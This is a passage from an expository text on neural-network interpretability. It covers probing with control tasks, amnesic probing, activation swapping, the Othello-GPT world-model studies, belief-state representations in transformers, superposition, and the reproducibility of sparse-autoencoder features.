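A probe also has its own weights, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with labels that the network could not have learned. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags.

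| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference "selectivity". The large hidden layer improved the real score by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may therefore come from word identities being easier to read there.

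A high control score shows that a probe could have memorized the answers, but not that it did on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it has only one random tag, so the ideal model for the control task is a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it seem the least selective one tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs complicated weights or many examples then gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is the same.

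### Readable information that the network does not use

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information can be read from a layer, not that the rest of the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removed the information and checked whether the network's behaviour changed.

They trained a linear probe and removed each activation's component along the probe's directions. For a layer of two units and a probe direction of (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the probe's output is zero. Other directions may still carry the same information, so they trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

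They applied this to the last layer of BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
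| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with the damage caused by removing the property, though six is a small number for such a comparison.

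Part of speech is the clearest case of information that BERT uses, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations, but the evidence is weaker because removing that information meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as harmful.

The 94% is high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for removing random directions, so BERT may use this information slightly after all. The method also removes anything correlated with the chosen property, and it leaves behind information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

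### Swapping activations between inputs

Removing information from a layer can show that the information matters, but not what the network does with it. Geiger and colleagues used a more specific intervention in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They ran a network on two inputs, copied some activations from one run into the other, and compared the new output with the output predicted by their hypothesis about what those activations represent.

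Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one group of units carries the sum of the first two. The network receives 1, 2 and 3 in one run and 4, 5 and 6 in another. The researcher copies the group's activations from the second run into the first. What the network should output depends on what the group carries:

| What the group carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
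| Sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Second number only | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| Total of all three | 15 |

Deleting the group would probably make the answer wrong in all three cases, whereas the swap distinguishes between them. The swap also leaves every activation in the group at a value that the network produces on real inputs. Geiger and colleagues tested networks that classify how the meanings of two sentences are related. They focused on pairs of inputs for which the swap should change the answer, because on other pairs a swap that had no effect would count as a success.

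A variable may be spread over several units instead of having its own, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version of the test for this case. The experimenter changes the layer's axes, swaps only the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, and then restores the original axes. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component is causally relevant and showing which causal role it has. Roles are harder to infer because the rest of the system also reacts to an intervention. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Similarly, when an experimenter removes an attention head from a language model, later parts of the network sometimes make up for some of the loss,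 by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance what operation they think the component performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

### Othello-GPT

For all of these methods, someone has to choose the variable, and a sensible choice can still be wrong. The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line.

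In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The transformer had eight layers, each with 512 activations per move, and had to predict a legal next move. The data contained only the names of squares, such as "E3", with no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

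They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 25% or more on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a nonlinear way.

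Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the probe linear and changed the variable it predicted. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate on the same network, whereas a linear probe for the colours reached 75%.

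The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but converting one into the other is not a linear operation:

| Disc | Player to move | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | Black |
| Mine | White | White |
| Yours | Black | White |
| Yours | White | Black |

A disc is black when "mine" and "black to move" are both true or both false. This is the negation of XOR, so a single linear unit can't compute it, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The nonlinear probes were therefore probably reading "mine or yours" and converting it to colour. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that detected empty squares and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about 76%, which would explain the 75%.

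In hindsight, the network's variable is the natural one, since the rules treat both players alike and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that copied information only from the current player's moves, or only from the opponent's. They call the original choice of labels an example of "projecting our preconceptions".

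Interventions confirmed that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues picked a disc, adjusted the activations until the probe reported the opposite colour, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Because Nanda and colleagues labelled discs "mine" or "yours" instead of by colour, they needed only to add a multiple of the corresponding direction to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

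This is unusually good evidence for a label, but the board does not explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the first one where the whole board was readable. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board directions still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both methods.

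Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of various designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with similar features.

### A posterior in the activations

An Othello board is hidden in the sense that the training data don't include it, but it isn't a latent variable in Farouni's stricter sense, because the list of moves fully determines it. A better test of a latent variable needs data that leave its value uncertain.

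Hidden Markov models supply such data, since an observer can usually only estimate the current state. Hinton's 2013 lecture *Recurrent neural networks* had already suggested what to look for. The state of a hidden Markov model is random, but the posterior, the probability of each state given the observations so far, is a fixed function of those observations. The hidden activations of a recurrent network are also a fixed function of the observations so far, so Hinton proposed thinking of them as the counterpart of the posterior, not of the state.

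Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this idea in transformers. They call the posterior over the current state a "belief state". If η is the posterior before a symbol x arrives, written as a row of probabilities, the posterior afterwards is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process moves from one state to another while producing x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

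The surveyor's second visit to the damp wall is a case of this formula. A leaking pipe keeps leaking with probability 0.9 and a leak makes the wall damp with probability 0.9, so the entry for "leaking to leaking, damp" is 0.81. The other entries for a damp wall are 0.02 for leaking to sound, 0.09 for sound to leaking and 0.18 for sound to sound. Starting from (0.66, 0.34), the calculation gives

ηT = (0.66 × 0.81 + 0.34 × 0.09, 0.66 × 0.02 + 0.34 × 0.18) ≈ (0.565, 0.074)

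and dividing by the total of 0.639 gives a probability of 0.88 for a leak, the same as before.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. The training data contained only the symbols. A posterior over the three states, given the symbols so far, consists of three probabilities that sum to 1. It therefore has two degrees of freedom and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The posteriors that can occur in this process form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the final layer to the correct posteriors and found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal.

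A linear map with 64 inputs might produce a good picture by overfitting, so they ran several controls:

- The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, as the network's predictions improved.
- A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, which keeps the target pattern but makes it meaningless, the fitted map sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

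The last control has the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random tags, and here the probe failed it completely, as it should.

In Mess3, however, posteriors that are close together also give similar predictions for the next symbol, so the network might have represented only those predictions, which it was trained to make. A process called Random-Random-XOR can distinguish these possibilities because different posteriors can give the same next-symbol prediction. It repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their XOR. When an observer who knows where each group of three begins has seen only the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. The observer's posterior still depends on the first bit, because that bit helps determine the third.

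Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of the 36 possible posteriors with the distances between the posteriors themselves, and then with the distances between their next-symbol predictions. R² was 0.95 for the posteriors, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but only 0.31 for the next-symbol predictions. The network had kept distinctions that were useless for predicting the next symbol but useful later. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the map worked only when it read all the layers together. The final layer can lose these distinctions because it only has to produce the next prediction.

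This result is stronger because the network never received the posteriors as training targets. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), by contrast, gives transformers a description of a new hidden Markov model with each sequence and trains them to output the posterior at every step. That design can test whether a transformer can do the calculation, but not whether it would learn to do so just by predicting symbols.

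### The belief is not the variable

The layer carries information about how probable each state is, not which state the process is in. Two runs of the process that produce the same symbols give identical activations, even if they end in different states. The activations can differ when different sequences end in the same state, because the symbols give different evidence. This is the same distinction as the one between the leak and the surveyor's 0.66, here in a network that researchers trained only to predict.

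The posterior also depends on the choice of hidden Markov model, because infinitely many such models can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn beliefs about the states of a minimal version, which the sequences determine. Even then, the axes are not determined. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that the numbers a language model needs to predict the next word are fixed only up to an invertible linear map, like the latent variables behind a classifier's labels. This is why Shai and colleagues' result concerns a plane in the 64-dimensional space rather than a pair of units.

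Representing several latent variables jointly can take far more dimensions than representing them separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes, each with a belief that varies in two dimensions. Every token encoded one symbol from each process, but the network received only an arbitrary number from 0 to 431. A joint belief about all five processes would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and each process had its own plane, nearly at right angles to the others. Larger networks, which had enough dimensions for the joint representation, gave similar results.

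Separate beliefs about the processes lose no information here because each token gives independent evidence about each process. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. If a token fits well with what is known about one process, it is more likely to be genuine, and so is better evidence about the other four. This makes beliefs about the processes correlated, which five separate beliefs can't represent. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training, when there was enough noise to make them useful. Recurrent networks showed a similar tendency, though less consistently.

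This is partly encouraging for anyone trying to label units, because a network may keep different latent variables apart without being explicitly trained to. But each variable here occupies a plane, so a label for a single unit or direction would describe only part of a belief.

### From toy processes to language

The processes in the 2024 experiments had at most five states and three symbols. For ordinary text, a full posterior would need more dimensions than a network has, and nobody can calculate the correct one to compare with the activations. Shai and colleagues also didn't intervene on the beliefs or look for the mechanism that updates them, so they showed only that the beliefs are readable from the activations. Someone has hand-built a transformer that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without linear beliefs, so these aren't necessary for good predictions and appear to be a product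 of training.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the latent variable. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone and compared it with an ideal observer, which was given the ring's transition rules and each direction's effect on the language model's word probabilities.

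Even the ideal observer's best guess about the current state was right only 76.2% of the time, because the text doesn't determine the state. A linear probe on the trained network was right 57.7% of the time and matched the ideal posterior with an R² of 0.49, well short of the near-perfect match in the toy processes. A control network trained on text in which the state jumped at random among all eight directions reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognizing the effects of each direction, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to reflect knowledge of how the states follow one another.

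Jerpelea also examined how the network arranged the eight states themselves, rather than its beliefs about them. The average activations for the states at first seemed to form a ring. But a state always follows one of its neighbours, so traces of the previous state could produce a ring on their own. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change of state, the ring was no longer the most prominent pattern, but it was still present. The true circular order fitted best out of the 2,520 possible orders, which it did not do in the control networks.

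### When a mapping can match anything

Researchers don't know the true variables in real language models, so they might try more flexible mappings to find them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can make even the swapping test meaningless. If the mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

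The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that the layer's possible activations can lead to every output. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variable for that input, and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse mapping can convert the altered coordinates into activations that give the required output. The swap then succeeds because of the mapping, just as a probe can succeed by memorizing random tags.

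Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences to complete such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With nonlinear mappings, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Allowing only linear mappings prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. But they found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match. A match is therefore more convincing if an equally flexible mapping fails on an untrained copy of the network. The nonlinear probes for Othello easily met that standard even though they were trained to predict the wrong variable.

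## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2026

A probe can only test for variables that someone has thought of. Labelling units one at a time avoids that limit, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. One unit in an image classifier, for example, seemed to detect both yellow dogs and bathtubs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

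"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) proposes that a layer can store more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, which it calls superposition. A layer of n units can have only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Overlap is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a layer of 768 units typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value.

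A unit can be polysemantic even if its layer does not use superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) mentions a simpler cause, that the features may be rotated relative to the units. If two units store two features at 45 degrees to the unit axes, both units respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own unit.

### Two features in one unit

In the smallest case of superposition, a single hidden unit h stores two features, x₁ and x₂, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The first has a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, and two ReLU output units try to recover them:

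h = x₁ − x₂

x₁′ = max(0, h), x₂′ = max(0, −h)

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Recovered x₁′ | Recovered x₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recovery is exact when at most one feature is active and fails when both are. In the last row, two fully active features give the same output as no active features. The ReLU is needed because without it the first row would give −0.8 for the second feature instead of 0.

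Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently, and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when it is. The network could instead devote the unit to x₁ and always guess the average for x₂. The expected squared errors are

devoted to x₁: p/3 − p²/4

shared: p²/3

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003, because both features are active in only one case in a hundred. If errors on x₂ matter only a tenth as much as errors on x₁, sharing pays only when p is below 0.16, since it now puts the important feature at risk for the sake of a minor one. (These figures keep the weights at +1 and −1, which training could adjust.)

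Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind while varying p and the importance of the second feature. The best solution changed abruptly from one arrangement to another, and they compare this change to a phase change in physics.

### What larger toy models store

When a network had two hidden units and five features of unequal importance, the number of features it stored depended on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

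Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. The network removes most of this interference with a small negative bias before the ReLU and compensates with slightly larger weights. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition, however sparse the features were. They kept only the most important features, as many as they had hidden units.

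Features that tended to occur together usually got perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together often got opposite ones. This could help explain why a polysemantic unit's meanings seem so unrelated. Dogs and bathtubs rarely appear in the same photograph, so confusing them when they do adds little to a network's overall error.

Elhage and colleagues generated their own data and trained their networks only to reproduce its features, so they knew which features the networks should store. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model to compare results with. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found carries over to real networks. They also had trouble defining a feature, and settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own unit, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

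### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores many features but only a few are active at a time, sparse coding might recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a fast way to do this for the billions of activations a language model can produce. Training one takes four steps.

1. Run text through the language model and record a, the list of n activations at one layer, for each word or word fragment.
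2. Compute the encoder's output, z = max(0, Ea + c). This list has m entries, where m is usually much larger than n.
3. Rebuild the activations as â = Dz + b. Each column of D is a dictionary entry, meaning a direction in the original layer, and the matching entry of z is the amount of it to use.
4. Adjust E, D, b and c by backpropagation to reduce the loss, leaving the language model unchanged:

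loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

This is the loss used in sparse coding, and its penalty again pushes most of the amounts to zero. Each column of D must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the amounts smaller.

The penalty also makes the amounts too small. If the activations are exactly 2 units along one dictionary entry and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the amount is 1.9. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts for each input, so the number of active entries is the same whether the text is simple or complicated. A JumpReLU SAE instead learns a threshold for each entry and sets any amount below it to zero.

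An SAE with two dictionary entries, +1 and −1, can separate the features in the smallest case of superposition, where two features share one unit, h. One SAE feature is active when h is positive and the other when h is negative, and together they reconstruct h exactly. But training would produce the same two entries if the unit stored a single quantity, such as a temperature that can be above or below average. The activations are the same in both cases, so the SAE cannot show whether two features share the unit or one feature uses both signs.

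Researchers use an SAE to interpret one set of hidden units by training another. The entries of z are hidden because they have no targets, and someone still has to label them. The method adds many new directions to label, few of which are active at once.

### The hope for a complete list

Trenton Bricken, Hoagy Cunningham and their colleagues published early SAEs for language models in 2023. They reported that many SAE features responded to a single recognizable property and were easier to interpret than units. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that by mid-2024 researchers could apply the method to models with billions of weights. Adly Templeton and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and others applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.

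These results raised hopes of a complete list of a network's features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's "true features". A complete list could be valuable for safety, because in principle someone could use it to check a claim such as "this model will never lie". For that purpose, the features must be readable, the list must include everything important, and a second attempt should produce the same list.

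### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the second requirement. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They then matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner, a lenient threshold that allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

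Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, each had about 33,000 features and shared 42% of them. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, each had about 131,000 features and shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The features that only one run found were harder to label on average, but some had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this label scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone studying only the SAE from that other run would not know that the first feature was missing.

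Features overlapped less in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. SAEs that penalized the size of activations were more stable than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier researchers had found that more than 90% of features matched in small dictionaries for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in the loss where training can stop. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a layer's activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses.

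### Different sizes, different features

Dictionary size also affects which features are found. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This might suggest that a larger dictionary is simply better because it reveals more detail.

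Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that this description is incomplete. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already contained much the same information, which was now counted twice.

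Small sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss features that larger ones find. For one layer of GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE's dictionary had no close match in a smaller SAE's dictionary of 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text that activated this feature than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

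A different problem with large dictionaries is that they can merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. A small dictionary might have one entry for each, so a blue square needs two entries. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. In a TopK SAE, this frees one of the k active entries for something else. If training instead penalises activation amounts, the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, because the combined direction must have length 1. Training for sparsity therefore favours a "blue square" entry even if colour and shape are independent and the network treats them separately.

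To find out whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke down a feature for rugby into entries for sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

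Given only the labels of a feature's components, a language model could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The components also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the list of components leaves out much of what distinguishes the Einstein feature. The experiment shows that many large-dictionary features can be partly broken down, but not that the components are the basic ones, since they come from another SAE whose size is also arbitrary.

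Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and did not test the largest dictionaries. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible advice for someone who needs a tool, but following it means giving up the idea that one dictionary is the definitive list of features.

### Readable features in random networks

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained features with plausible labels. This result casts doubt on readability as evidence of what a network has learned. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and also found features whose labels scored well.

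The activations of a transformer with random weights still depend on the text, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to a particular word, just as Hewitt and Liang's probes could recognize words well enough to memorize random tags. A label such as "the word 'however'" may then be accurate, but it describes a pattern in the text that the random layers preserve, not something the network has learned.

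Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability across seeds does separate the two cases. A large share of the trained GPT-2's SAE features reappeared in nearly every run with a new seed, but that share was far smaller for the random GPT-2. Stability is therefore a useful check alongside readability, although features could also be stable because every run has the same bias.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

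Paulo and Belrose compared whole dictionaries, so their figures do not measure the importance of the features that failed to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The average was about 0.75. Roughly half the features were stable (appearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and about a tenth were unstable (appearing in at most 5%).

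Removing a set of stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. This evidence suggests that someone who interprets a model using one SAE will often miss minor details of spelling and punctuation, but will less often miss something that matters much to the model's predictions.

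The share of stable features depends on the SAE design. The table compares three designs with about 60 active features per input. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Design | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on amounts | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

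The most stable design also reproduces the activations least well. More training did not solve the problem for the TopK design, whose unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments.

Unstable features did not reappear individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the layer's activation space in every run. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, where the data determined the plane that contained "verbal" and "numerical" ability but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 spread over the whole space and 20 crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they still tended to span the same plane from run to run.

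In GPT-2 the shared region is far larger than a plane. The unstable features spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions and the stable ones over about 80%, by a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills. Agreement on such a large region is a much weaker result than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the artificial data show how instability *can* arise, and that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

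They also pooled the features from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and used them to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reproduced the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had many more stable features. This method requires training several SAEs first, so the trade-off remains for someone who trains only one.

### A fixed dictionary need not fix the codes

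Even if every run found the same dictionary, two SAEs could still use different entries for the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, this can happen even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well.

A dictionary for two units shows how. Its entries are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and an SAE may use two at a time. The activations (1, 1) are equal to

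1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

and also to

1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.8, −0.6)

Both descriptions are exact and use two entries. If the four entries were labelled "French", "legal", "contract" and "formal", one SAE's labels would describe a French legal text and the other's a formal contract. A penalty on the sum of the amounts would favour the second description, because 1.4 + 0.2 is less than 1 + 1, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

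Nelson and colleagues then give conditions under which both the dictionary and the amounts are nearly the same in every run, apart from order and sign. The main one concerns entries that the SAE uses together, or uses for two different inputs. For any amounts z on such a set of entries, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with δ less than 1. If two sets of amounts, z and z′, produced the same activations, D(z − z′) would be zero. The left-hand inequality then forces z − z′ to be zero as well, so the two sets must be identical. The four-entry dictionary fails this test because the difference between its two descriptions is a nonzero list of amounts that produces nothing.

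The other conditions are that the reconstruction error is low for almost all inputs and that the entries occur in varied combinations and amounts. For example, if two entries always occurred together in the same proportions, one combined entry would work equally well, and researchers could not separate the two using the activations. Unlike the classical theorems on sparse coding, this theorem requires the inequality only for combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate from samples how close an SAE comes to satisfying it.

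Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK design. They allowed negative amounts, so that one entry can represent both ends of a scale, such as temperature in the earlier example. They added a penalty for overlap between entries likely to be active together. They also replaced the one-step encoder with five steps, following Gregor and LeCun's idea of turning the steps of sparse coding into layers.

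The table shows how closely two runs agreed on which dictionary entries were active. After the two dictionaries are matched, the score is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either. DINOv2 is an image model.

| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative amounts allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
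| Overlap penalty added | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The full design was almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but those data suited it because they consisted of sparse combinations of fixed directions, with negative amounts as common as positive ones. On real activations, it was less stable than plain TopK, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Each SAE for Pythia used 40 entries per input, so a score of 0.375 means that two runs agreed on about 22 of them. Two runs of the best design agreed on about 31.

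Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is training, which does not reliably find the best solution. Alternatively, real activations may not be sparse combinations of fixed directions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the directions are known only for the artificial data.

Greater stability also made little difference on one practical test in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. All four designs were between 90.6% and 90.9% accurate at detecting concepts that researchers had specified in advance. A dictionary can evidently detect known concepts well enough without being unique.

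### From finding features to changing them

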